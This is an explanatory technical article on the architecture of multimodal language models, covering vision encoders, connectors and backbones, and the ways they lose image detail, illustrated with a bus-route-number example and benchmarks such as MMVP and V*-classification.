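# How multimodal large language models are built, and where their errors arise

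## What a multimodal language model is and how an image passes through it

A multimodal large language model is a language model that accepts images, video or audio as well as text. Each kind of input is called a modality. The models described here produce text, such as an answer to a user's question about a photograph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. Their developers have not published the full designs, so the details below come from open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and inspect.

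Most multimodal language models have three parts. An encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small connector converts those lists into the format the language model accepts, and the language model, called the backbone, writes the answer. *Connector-S*, a survey of connector designs by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, describes this as the mainstream layout. The backbone is easiest to explain first because the other two parts have to fit its input format.

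### The language model

A language model computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) describes an early multimodal system built on a 7-billion-parameter language model with a list of 32,000 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the model learned in training. In Vicuna-7B, the language model in the example below, each embedding has 4,096 numbers.

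A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. The central operation in each layer is attention, which moves information between positions in the sequence. From the vector at each position, the layer computes three more vectors, called the query, key and value. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones to get a score for each pair, then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. It uses the weighted average of the values to update the vector at the current position. In "The bus was late because it had broken down", for example, the position of "it" can pick up information from the position of "bus". A small network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure. Some newer models reduce the computation that attention requires. *ASTERISM* (2026), a study of questions about several images,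 reports that Qwen3.5-9B uses linear attention, which avoids comparing every pair of positions, in three of every four layers.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every entry in the token list. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. During training on a large body of text, an optimiser adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable.

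The sequence can include any vector of the right length, not only vectors that come from words, and multimodal models depend on this.

### The design as a formula

The usual design is a composition of functions, which Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write out formally. In plain notation:

answer = LM(join(connector(encoder(image)), embed(text)))

"Embed" is the lookup of token embeddings, "join" puts the two sequences end to end, and "LM" is the backbone, run once for each token of the answer. The probability of a whole answer with tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on is a product:

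p(answer | image, text) = p(w₁ | image, text) × p(w₂ | image, text, w₁) × p(w₃ | image, text, w₁, w₂) × …

In the formula, the question enters only at "join", so the encoder and the connector produce the same output whatever the user asks. They have to preserve details before the question can determine which ones matter, although some connectors take the question as an extra input. The backbone cannot access the pixels, so if a detail is missing from the connector's output, the backbone can only guess it from context.

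### One photograph, step by step

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model that is old but simple enough to follow completely. Its encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained contrastively, which means it learned to match images with their captions. In the 7B version, the encoder has 24 layers and the backbone, Vicuna-7B, has 32 (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). Suppose the photograph shows a route 38 bus on a street, and the question is "What number is on the bus?"

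The software first scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. A phone picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels keeps less than one percent of its pixels at this step, before any neural network has run. Each remaining pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue.

The encoder divides the 336 by 336 pixel picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each with 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes how encoders of this type flatten each patch into one list and multiply it by a learned matrix to get a vector. Attention layers then exchange information among the patches, so the vector for a patch of bus window can also reflect the bus around it. The encoder outputs 576 features of 1,024 numbers each.

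The connector is a two-layer network with about 21 million parameters (1,024 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 4,096). It converts each of the 576 features separately, turning 1,024 numbers into an image token of 4,096 numbers. The array grows fourfold, from about 590,000 numbers to 2.4 million, but it contains no new information about the street, because the connector computes everything from the encoder's features. The backbone determines the width of the tokens. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the output as 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers for a wider backbone in the same pipeline.

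If the tokenizer splits the question into seven tokens, counting the question mark, "embed" gives 7 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Together with the image tokens, they form a sequence of 583 vectors, almost 99 percent of which come from the image. Real prompts also contain a standing instruction and some markers, which this count leaves out.

The 32 layers of the backbone process this sequence. At the position of the question mark, attention can draw on all 576 image tokens and on the question. The final vector at that position gives the probabilities for the first token of the answer, perhaps "The". Appending that token brings the sequence to 584 vectors, and the backbone then computes the next token. This repeats until the backbone produces a token that marks the end. If the model makes no errors, the text reads "The number is 38."

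### Why builders reuse pretrained parts

The main reason to build on a pretrained image encoder and language model is that training them from scratch takes far more computation. SigLIP 2, a widely used encoder, processed 40 billion image–text samples during training. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) converts this to about 10 trillion image tokens. LLaVA-1.5, which started from pretrained parts, needed 558,000 image–text pairs to train its connector and 665,000 examples for instruction tuning, the later training on questions and answers. The two stages took roughly 26 hours on eight A100 processors.

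Builders also want to keep what the language model learned from text. *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 125 models, reports that most keep the language model, or backbone, frozen, meaning its parameters don't change, or tune it only lightly. In an early experiment, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues compared frozen and trained backbones. They trained a system on about three million captioned images, then tested it on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, without any training on such questions. The system scored 29.5 percent with a frozen backbone and 24.0 percent when the caption training also changed the backbone. A system that started from random parameters scored 0.0 percent.

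The same experiment included a control model trained with every image blacked out, and it still scored 26.2. Only 3.3 of the 29.5 points therefore depended on the images. The rest came from the language prior, which is what the backbone would expect from the text alone.

The score of zero does not prove that pretrained parts are necessary, because three million captions are very little text to learn a language from. Brown and colleagues trained whole models from scratch on far more data and found that an encoder trained together with the backbone did as well as a pretrained one for the same total computation.

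### A short history

The early models described here are far less capable than current systems. *Frozen* (Tsimpoukelli et al., 2021) trained an image encoder by backpropagating through a language model whose weights stayed fixed, and represented each image as just two vectors. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue et al., 2022) froze both the vision model and a language model of up to 70 billion parameters. A module between them reduced each image to 64 visual tokens. *Flamingo* departed from the formula above by bringing in the image through new attention layers inside the language model, whereas LLaVA joins the image to the text at the input. Gates on these layers began at zero, so the model initially behaved exactly like the original language model.

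In January 2023, *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) connected two frozen models with a 188-million-parameter module that condensed the image into 32 vectors. It scored 65.0 on VQAv2, against 56.3 for the largest *Flamingo*, with one fifty-fourth as many trainable parameters. That April, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented the first LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its connector was a single matrix W, which multiplied each encoder feature to produce an image token. They trained W alone on 595,000 image–caption pairs, then W and the backbone together on 158,000 examples that a text-only model had generated from captions and object positions. In October, LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with the two-layer network.

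Many open models of 2026 still follow this plan. Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-8B all use the Qwen3-8B language model with different encoders, as the benchmark paper *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) points out. Most of the growth has been in the backbone. The *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a 400-million-parameter encoder attached to a 16-billion-parameter language model. The 2026 model card for *Kimi K3*, from the same developer, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total, with 401 million in the encoder. Kimi K3's developers departed from the older recipe by training the encoder from scratch with the backbone. Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small, released in July 2026, have no separate encoder.

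### Two meanings of "alignment"

In AI safety, alignment usually means making a system act in accordance with human intentions or values. In work on multimodal models, it more often means making encoder features usable by the language model, and "alignment training" has only that sense here. Liu and colleagues use both meanings in one paper. Their introduction mentions assistants "aligned with human intent", and a few pages later they call the stage that trains only W "feature alignment" and compare it to training a visual tokenizer for the frozen language model. The two properties are independent, so a model may describe every photograph correctly and still comply with a harmful request.

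### Four ways the pipeline can fail

Two photographs of the street are identical except that the bus is on route 38 in one and route 36 in the other. If a model answers "38" for both, it has lost the difference somewhere between the pixels and the answer. There are four possibilities.

- The encoder never recorded the detail. After scaling, the digits may cover only a patch or two, and the 576 features come out practically the same for both photographs. No change to the later parts can bring the number back.
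- The connector lost it. The features differ, but the image tokens do not.
- The connector kept the detail in a form that the backbone cannot use. The image tokens differ, but in a way to which the layers of the backbone, shaped mostly by text, do not respond.
- The backbone ignored it. The detail is there in usable form, and a differently worded question might bring it out, but the answer follows something else, such as the language prior.

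Researchers use the term "readout failure" when information is present in a model's internal vectors but does not determine the answer. The term can cover both information in a form the model cannot use and information the model could use but does not. Telling these cases apart takes further experiments.

A real case shows how hard the diagnosis can be. Li and colleagues examined a photograph from a collection taken by blind and low-vision people, paired with the question "What is the fifth number?" LLaVA wrongly answered "18". The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the encoder's features from the image tokens, and several of the patches it reconstructed worst were in the part of the image that contained the answer. This is consistent with the connector losing information. But the connector may instead have rearranged the information in a way the separate network did not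 learn to undo, and Li and colleagues caution that they may be measuring a changed representation "rather than true loss".

Comparing finished models does not settle such questions either. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Molmo2-8B scores highest on two tests, locating a marker and telling left from right. The paper attributes the lead to the vision components, because Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same language model as Molmo2-8B. The comparison suggests this, but the three models also come from different developers and were trained on different data. Instruction tuning also usually changes the language model, so the three copies may have been identical only at the start.

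### Linear probes

A more direct method is to examine the vectors inside one model with a simple classifier called a linear probe. The researcher runs many labelled images through the model, such as photographs of buses on routes 36 and 38, and collects the vectors at one point in the pipeline. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in each vector and predicts "38" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Training sets only the probe's weights and threshold, leaving the model unchanged. If the probe does clearly better than chance on new photographs, the vectors contain the route number in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

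Probes at successive points can narrow down where a failure occurs. If a probe succeeds on the encoder's features but fails on the image tokens, the connector is the likely cause. If probes succeed at both points and the model still answers wrongly, the fault probably lies further on, but the probes cannot show whether the backbone could not use the information or simply did not. The probe learned from labelled examples where the route number sits in the vector, and the backbone may never have had comparable training.

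A probe can fail even when the information is present, because detecting it may require a more complex classifier or more examples. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If most of the buses on route 38 are red, a probe meant to detect the route may detect the colour instead. Even a well-controlled success shows only that the information is available, and the model may not use it to produce its answer.

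To test whether a model uses the information in its internal vectors, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they replace some of these vectors with vectors from another run and observe whether the answer changes. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, did this with Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small on 1,142 questions that each require both a picture and a sound recording. They ran the question, picture and sound separately through the early layers, then merged the vectors and ran them through the remaining layers. Accuracy was the same as when all three went through every layer together, so the models did not need any exchange between modalities in the early layers to answer these questions. A probe on those layers could have shown what the vectors contained, but not whether the models needed the exchange.

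## What vision encoders keep and drop

Nearly all encoders in current multimodal models are vision transformers, which apply attention layers like those of a language model to patches of an image. This architecture can retain a great deal of detail, but how much an encoder keeps depends largely on its training task and the number of pixels it receives.

### Inside a vision transformer

An image of H by W pixels gives N = HW/P² patches of P by P pixels, and the encoder multiplies each patch by a learned matrix E. Xiao (2025), in *Vision Encoders in Vision-Language Models*, a survey of more than 70 models, writes the input to the first layer as

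z₀ = [c; Ex₁; Ex₂; …; Ex_N] + E_pos

Here x₁ to x_N are the patches, c is an extra learned vector called the class token, and E_pos contains one position vector for each place in the sequence. Multiplying by E need not lose any information. In LLaVA-1.5's encoder, it turns the 588 numbers in each patch into 1,024, so with a suitable E one could recover every pixel value.

The encoder adds position vectors because attention computes its scores from the contents of the patch vectors and ignores their order. Without them, shuffling the patches would only shuffle the outputs, and a bus above a road would give the same set of features as a road above a bus. CLIP uses a learned table of position vectors for one fixed grid. Many newer encoders instead use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the patch's row and column. The score for two patches then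 depends on the distance and direction between them, and the method works for a grid of any size.

In the attention layers that follow, each patch can use information from every other patch, not only from earlier ones as in the language model. The 336-pixel street photograph gives 577 vectors, including the class token, so one round of attention computes 577 × 577 scores, or about 333,000. Because the patches exchange information, a patch's vector can come to describe that patch less closely.

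The encoder outputs one vector for each patch, plus a class token that summarizes the whole image. CLIP's training compares only the class token with the caption, so the last layer's patch vectors don't affect the training loss. LLaVA therefore takes its 576 patch features from the layer before.

### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs. A second network, the text encoder, turns each caption into a single vector. The software scales the image vector x and the caption vector y to length one, so their dot product x·y is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For image i in a batch, the loss is

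−log( exp(τ xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ xᵢ·yⱼ) )

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and τ is a learned scale. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption. CLIP computes the same quantity for each caption over all the images, and averages everything.

Take a batch of three photographs captioned "A red bus in the street", "A dog asleep on a sofa" and "Boats in a harbour". Suppose τ is 10 and the cosines, multiplied by τ, are as follows.

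| | Bus caption | Dog caption | Boats caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus photograph | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog photograph | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Boats photograph | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For the bus photograph, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4, which add up to 30.2. The correct caption gets a probability of 20.1/30.2 = 0.67, so the loss is −ln 0.67 = 0.41. The loss is 0.24 for the dog photograph and 0.41 for the boats photograph, and the average of the three is 0.35. The columns give the same values because this table is symmetric, so the loss for the batch is also 0.35. If all the scores were equal, the loss would be ln 3 = 1.10. Training raises the scores on the diagonal relative to the others.

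The three captions would be just as easy to tell apart if the encoder dropped the route number on the bus. Even captioning the image "A route 38 bus" would change little, since the word "bus" already separates it from the dog and the boats.

The route number starts to matter when the batch contains a near-duplicate. If a route 36 bus replaces the boats and both bus captions name the route, an encoder that drops the digits gives the two bus photographs the same vector, with scores of perhaps 3 for each bus caption and 1 for the dog. The model therefore assigns each bus photograph's own caption a probability of only 0.47, for a loss of 0.76. Training can't reduce the average loss for those two photographs below ln 2 = 0.69 unless the encoder distinguishes them.

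A contrastive objective therefore rewards an encoder for keeping whatever distinguishes an image's caption from the others in the batch. Captions seldom mention how many windows a building has, which way a dog is facing or what is printed in small type on a label. When they do, a coarser difference is usually enough to find the match. Large batches help somewhat because they contain more near-duplicates. *Clipstral* (Tomasini, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) describes a new encoder from the company Mistral that was trained on about 150,000 pairs at each step. But even in a batch of that size, the encoder gets no direct reward for keeping a detail that no caption mentions.

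This argument about incentives doesn't show that the details are missing. The loss doesn't penalise a patch feature for retaining a digit, and some captions include counts or the text of shop signs. Whether a given detail survives has to be tested by experiment.

### SigLIP and DINO

Google's SigLIP replaces the competition between captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for every image and caption in the batch. The loss for image i and caption j is

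−log σ( zᵢⱼ (τ xᵢ·yⱼ + b) )

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The label zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and b is a learned offset. With b = −2, the bus photograph and the boats caption from the table get 2 − 2 = 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, that pair contributes 0.69 to the loss, whatever the other captions are. This makes large batches easier to spread over many processors. It does little for the route number, because the label still records only whether a caption belongs to an image.

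SigLIP 2, the encoder of Qwen3-VL, changes the training objective more. Its builders added a small decoder that writes captions and predicts a region's coordinates from its description, so training directly rewards features that record positions. Xiao also reports that SigLIP 2, with 400 million parameters, outperforms the 5.9-billion-parameter InternViT-6B on most benchmarks for multimodal models, and concludes that the training method matters more than size.

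Meta's DINOv2 is trained without captions. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops or altered versions of the same image, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's, by the rule θₜ ← λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ with λ close to 1. In a second loss, the student has to predict the teacher's output at the positions of patches hidden from the student. This trains the individual patch features directly, and predicting them well requires information about local structure and layout. A further term pushes the vectors of different images apart, which keeps the network from giving every image the same output.

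Self-supervised training of this kind can also make an encoder drop details. If the two versions of an image differ in colour, for example, training rewards the student for ignoring colour. In Xiao's survey, self-supervised encoders do better on spatial relations, counting and depth, while encoders trained on captions do better on general meaning and on reading text. The weakness in reading may be partly due to the training data. *Scaling Language Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, 2025) found that training on a higher share of images containing text was especially effective at improving scores on text and charts.

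### The MMVP test

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for CLIP's weak points by comparing it with DINOv2. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs of images whose CLIP vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 but whose DINOv2 vectors had one below 0.6. They inspected the pairs by hand and wrote questions about the visible differences, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

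A model got credit for a pair of images only if it answered correctly for both, so random guessing would score 25 percent. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7 percent. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above chance, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people, who answered 95.7 percent of the individual questions correctly.

The researchers also tested encoders alone by having them match two images with two short descriptions. They sorted the items into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. The 336-pixel version of CLIP matched 20.0 percent of the pairs correctly, SigLIP about 37 percent, and the best encoder 39.3 percent. An encoder with five billion parameters reached only 33.3 percent. Patterns that were hard for CLIP also tended to be hard for LLaVA-1.5, with a correlation above 0.7, although nine patterns are a small sample.

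Changing the encoder gave more direct evidence. In the first LLaVA, a mixture of one quarter CLIP and three quarters DINOv2 features raised the MMVP score from 5.5 to 18.7 percent but lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 81.8 to 75.8. In LLaVA-1.5, interleaving image tokens from both encoders brought a smaller MMVP gain, from 24.7 to 28.0 percent. The benchmark favours DINOv2 because the researchers had kept only image pairs that DINOv2 could tell apart.

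The selection rule does not establish the blindness that the title suggests. Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart, so they are not identical. The rule also compared summary vectors for whole images, whereas LLaVA receives patch features. On some tasks, linear probes on those patch features have since found the correct answer where the complete model got it wrong.

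Open models have improved a great deal on MMVP. *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.0 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 80.7 percent for InternVL3.5-14B. These must be scores on single questions, for which chance is 50 percent, because 79.0 percent of the 150 pairs would be 118.5 pairs. Qwen3-VL-8B therefore got 63 of the 300 questions wrong, and those errors could fall in anywhere from 32 to 63 pairs. Under the original rule, which credits a pair only if both answers are correct, it would score between 58 and 79 percent, far above LLaVA-1.5 but still below people.

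Some of the remaining errors seem to arise after the encoder. Yang and colleagues compared methods that change how the backbone processes image tokens without changing the model's parameters. One method raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy from 71.7 to 78.3 percent, or 20 more correct answers, with the same encoder. The same method lowered InternVL3.5-14B's accuracy by one point, so part of the gain may be luck.

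Newer tests of closed models give mixed results. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. The best of eight models, GPT-6-Astra, solved 65.6 percent of them in at least one of three attempts, and 27.5 percent of the counting questions. The researchers had removed questions that models already answered reliably, which lowers scores. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 90.1 percent on counting in *Vision Evals*, a test without that filter from the software vendor Roboflow. Both tests grade only final answers, so their results cannot show whether the encoder caused an error.

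### What resolution costs

Training can't preserve a detail that the software removed when it scaled the image down. Suppose a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and a digit on the bus fits in a 100-by-100-pixel square, one fortieth of the photograph's width. The table compares two input sizes for a square image divided into 14-by-14-pixel patches.

| | 336 pixels | 1,344 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the digit, in pixels | 8.4 | 33.6 |
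| Area of the digit, in patches | 0.36 | 5.8 |
| Patches in the whole image | 576 | 9,216 |
| Pairs of patches in each round of attention | 0.33 million | 85 million |
| Image tokens if the model merges 2 × 2 patches | 144 | 2,304 |

At a resolution of 336 pixels, the digit shrinks from 10,000 pixels to about 70. Its strokes are one or two pixels wide, and a 3 and an 8 may differ in only a few pixels. At 1,344 pixels the difference is clear, but there are 16 times as many patches and 256 times as many pairs of patches. Merging neighbouring patches reduces computation in the backbone, but merging them at the end of the encoder doesn't reduce computation in the encoder itself.

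Higher resolution doesn't fix every failure, because some details that models miss, such as the direction a dog is facing, are already visible at low resolution. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, raising the input of the first LLaVA from 224 to 336 pixels improved its MMVP score only from 5.5 to 6.0.

Models sometimes recognize more in a smaller version of an image. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) used 112 generated scenes, each with a word or an object hidden in its large-scale pattern of light and dark. When asked directly what was hidden, none of the eleven models tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and LLaVA-1.5, found more than about 5 percent of the words or objects. After the researchers shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels, every model found more than 90 percent. LLaVA-1.5 scales every image to 336 pixels, so it processed the same number of patches in both conditions, and the improvement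 must have come from removing the fine texture.

### Tiles and native resolution

An encoder built for images of 336 by 336 pixels can process a larger image in pieces. The software cuts a picture of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels into 16 tiles of 336 by 336, encodes each tile separately and joins the features. It usually adds a small version of the whole picture as a 17th piece. Each piece produces 576 image tokens, for a total of 9,792. LLaVA-NeXT and the InternVL models use versions of this method. Attention inside the encoder covers about 5.6 million token pairs for the 17 pieces, compared with 85 million if the encoder processed the full-size picture at once.

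The saving comes from preventing patches in different tiles from exchanging information. If a boundary runs through the route number, one tile contains a 3, its neighbour contains an 8, and no feature from either describes "38". The small version shows the whole number, but each digit is only 8 pixels high. A car on a boundary appears as two partial cars, which the backbone may count twice. When two objects are in different tiles, the encoder doesn't represent which is further left, so the backbone has to infer this from the order of the tokens or from markers between tiles, and it may well succeed. Overlapping tiles would keep more objects whole, but they would require more tokens and could lead the backbone to count objects in the overlap twice.

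When a picture doesn't fit a whole number of tiles, the software has to stretch it or add blank borders.

Native-resolution encoders avoid the cuts by accepting images of different sizes and proportions. Google's NaViT packs the patches of several images into one sequence during training, so a wide picture and a tall one can share a batch without being stretched. Clipstral's encoder rounds each side to a multiple of 28 pixels and merges patches two by two, which gives HW/28² tokens. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels produces about 61,000 patches, which merge into about 15,000 tokens. Processing that many takes a lot of compute, so systems advertised as native-resolution often limit image size and scale down anything larger.

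An encoder that accepts large images may have been trained on few of them. When training Clipstral, Tomasini and colleagues limited the longer side of images to 224 pixels nine times out of ten, and to 1,036 pixels otherwise. Clipstral's accuracy on ordinary benchmarks held steady between those two sizes, but PE-Core-L, an encoder from Meta, lost accuracy on large inputs.

### Small details in large photographs

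Ordinary benchmarks mostly test recognition of a picture's main subject, so good scores on large inputs don't show that an encoder uses the extra pixels. Tomasini and colleagues therefore built a harder test, V\*-classification, which Mistral released with Clipstral on 30 November 2026. It has 191 photographs, averaging 2,246 by 1,583 pixels, each with two to four captions that describe the same scene but differ in one small detail. In a view of the Seine, for example, the statues on a distant bridge are golden in one caption and white in another. The encoder turns the photograph and each caption into vectors, and its answer is the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. The test is zero-shot, meaning the encoder gets no training on the task.

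The 14 encoders scored between 36.0 and 45.5 percent on the full photographs, where random choice would score 36.0 percent. Clipstral scored 40.3 percent. For ten of the encoders, the 95 percent confidence interval included chance. People who could zoom in scored 98.6 percent.

Part of the failure comes from some text encoders cutting off the long captions before the detail that matters. PE-Core-L's text encoder accepts at most 32 tokens, so it truncated every caption. But Clipstral, EmbeddingGemma 2 and the two Qwen3-VL embedding models truncated none, and they scored between 40.3 and 45.5.

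The researchers then cropped each photograph to the region around the detail, without enlarging it. Clipstral's score rose to 67.5 percent and the best model's to 68.1 percent. The detail covered as many pixels as before, so too few pixels can't explain the low scores on the full images.

Pooling is a likely cause. Clipstral reduces an average full photograph to about 4,500 merged tokens, then keeps only the largest value among them in each of 1,024 dimensions. A golden statue can affect the result only in dimensions where its tokens exceed all the others. The smallest crops have 144 tokens, so the detail's tokens have far fewer others to exceed. Pooling may not be the only cause, because the crops also remove distracting objects and are closer to the sizes Clipstral trained on.

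In the matching test, the encoder has to produce one vector, v, for the photograph, independently of the captions. The choice between captions with vectors t₁ and t₂ then depends on the sign of v·(t₁ − t₂). Because the captions are nearly identical, t₁ − t₂ is usually small, and minor errors in either encoder can reverse the result. A multimodal language model doesn't normally pool its image features into one vector, so the backbone can attend to different features depending on the question.

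The test is informative mainly when an encoder passes. If the encoder consistently picks the right caption, the detail must be in the image vector, and so must have been in the patch features used to produce it. A failure could mean that the patch features lacked the detail, pooling removed it, or the text encoder missed it. Even if the encoder passes, a backbone may not use the detail.

Tests on single vectors can still help in choosing an encoder. One group of tasks in *MIEB Massive Image Embedding Benchmark* (Xiao, 2025) compares the meanings of sentences shown as images. The paper reports that encoders' scores on these tasks had a correlation of over 99 percent with the text-reading scores of multimodal models that use the same encoders. This finding may not carry over to small objects or positions.

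A more direct method is to swap the encoder inside a complete model. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge* (2026) did this and found that a better language model raised all benchmark scores about equally, while a better encoder helped disproportionately with fine-grained classification, such as telling similar species apart.

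## Connectors between the encoder and the language model

An encoder turns a large image into thousands of feature vectors, usually of a different width from the backbone's token embeddings. Every connector converts these vectors to the embeddings' width. Many also reduce the number of vectors, which saves computation in the backbone but makes several patches share one image token. A few designs feed image features into later layers of the backbone, either in addition to its input or instead of it.

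### Linear layers and two-layer networks

The simplest connector multiplies each feature z by one learned matrix to get an image token h:

h = Wz

The first LLaVA works this way. For features of 1,024 numbers and a backbone of width 4,096, W has 1,024 × 4,096 = 4.2 million parameters. LLaVA-1.5 uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP) instead, which here means two matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

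h = W₂ GELU(W₁z)

GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Without it, the two layers would be equivalent to the single matrix W₂W₁, so the second layer would add nothing. W₁ is as large as W, and W₂ adds another 16.8 million parameters. Together, the two matrices have about 21 million parameters, or 0.3 percent of the number in a 7-billion-parameter backbone.

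Both connectors produce one image token per patch. Liu and colleagues measured the second layer's contribution by changing only the connector. The score on GQA, a set of questions about objects in photographs and their relations, rose from 46.8 to 47.3 percent. On MM-Vet, which grades longer answers, it rose from 26.3 to 27.8. They then added training questions about general knowledge and printed text, which raised the GQA score by another 2.7 points, so the training data mattered more than the extra layer.

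### Merging neighbouring patches

A merging connector joins the features of neighbouring patches end to end and applies an MLP to the longer vector. For squares of 2 × 2 patches, the formula is

h = W₂ GELU(W₁[z₁; z₂; z₃; z₄])

In Qwen2.5-VL, each feature has 1,280 numbers, so four features joined together make a vector of 5,120. The first matrix keeps that width, and the second reduces it to 3,584, the width of the 7B model's backbone. The connector therefore has 5,120 × 5,120 + 5,120 × 3,584 = 44.6 million parameters, and it turns 576 features into 144 tokens.

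Joining the features preserves the arrangement of the patches, so a 3 in one patch and an 8 in the patch to its right produce a different vector from an 8 followed by a 3. But 3,584 numbers cannot represent every possible combination of 5,120 numbers, so the connector may have to discard some differences between patches.

Other connectors merge patches with convolutions, which compute each output from a small neighbourhood of features and use the same weights across the image. *Honeybee* (2023) introduced a well-known example, the C-Abstractor, which combines convolutional blocks with an averaging step and lets the builder choose the number of output tokens.

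### Resamplers and the Q-Former

A resampler produces the same number of tokens for every image. It contains M learned vectors, called queries, which attend to the encoder's features. Ma, Xie and Qin (2025), in *Efficiently Integrate Large Language Models with Visual Perception*, a survey of 34 models, give the standard attention formula:

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

In a resampler, Q holds the M learned queries. The keys K and values V come from the N image features, d is the width of the queries and keys, and softmax turns scores into weights. The output has M rows, whatever N is. With 64 queries and 576 features, one round of attention computes 36,864 scores. A full resampler stacks several of these layers, with small networks between them.

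Flamingo's connector is the Perceiver resampler, and BLIP-2's is the Q-Former. An and colleagues explain that the Q-Former alternates between layers in which the queries attend to the image and layers in which they exchange information with one another. A linear layer then converts the 32 outputs to the width of the language model. InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2, also feeds the user's question into the Q-Former, so its image tokens can depend on the question.

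Each output of the attention formula is a weighted average over the whole image, and averaging can lose local arrangement. If a query gives half its weight to the patch with the 3 and half to the patch with the 8, the average is the same for "38" and "83" unless the features also record where each digit is. Encoders do add position information, and another query may weight the two patches differently, so the loss isn't inevitable. But a resampler has to learn to preserve an arrangement that a merging connector receives directly. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports that MiniCPM-V 2.6 adds two-dimensional position vectors to its 64-query resampler.

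### Three connectors on the same number of patches

Li and colleagues list the sizes of three real connectors for an image of 576 patches. The last three rows of the table follow from those sizes.

| | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | MLP | 2 × 2 merging and MLP | Resampler |
| Encoder features | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 1,280 | 576 × 1,152 |
| Image tokens | 576 × 4,096 | 144 × 3,584 | 64 × 4,096 |
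| Connector parameters | 21 million | 45 million | 743 million |
| Patches per token | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Numbers out for each number in | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Operations in a 7B backbone | 8.1 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 0.9 trillion |

The estimate in the last row counts two operations per parameter for each image token. It leaves out the attention scores, and including them would widen the gap.

Idefics2's connector is large because its three resampler layers work at the backbone's full width. The small networks in those layers alone have about 600 million parameters. But the connector needs only about 0.2 trillion operations per image, and it saves the backbone more than 7 trillion operations compared with processing 576 tokens. The main drawbacks of a large connector are the memory it uses and the data needed to train it.

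### What a shorter sequence costs

A fixed number of queries is a problem for dense documents. Suppose a scanned page of 980 × 980 pixels contains 3,000 characters. The encoder divides it into 4,900 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. A connector that keeps every patch gives the backbone 4,900 tokens. Merging each 2 × 2 block of patches reduces this to 1,225 tokens, or one for every 2.4 characters. A resampler with 64 queries gives one token for every 47 characters.

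A vector of 4,096 numbers could in principle encode 47 characters, but the connector would have to learn to pack them in and the backbone would have to learn to extract them. Unless the connector also receives the question, it has to encode all the text on the page, even if the user wants only one date.

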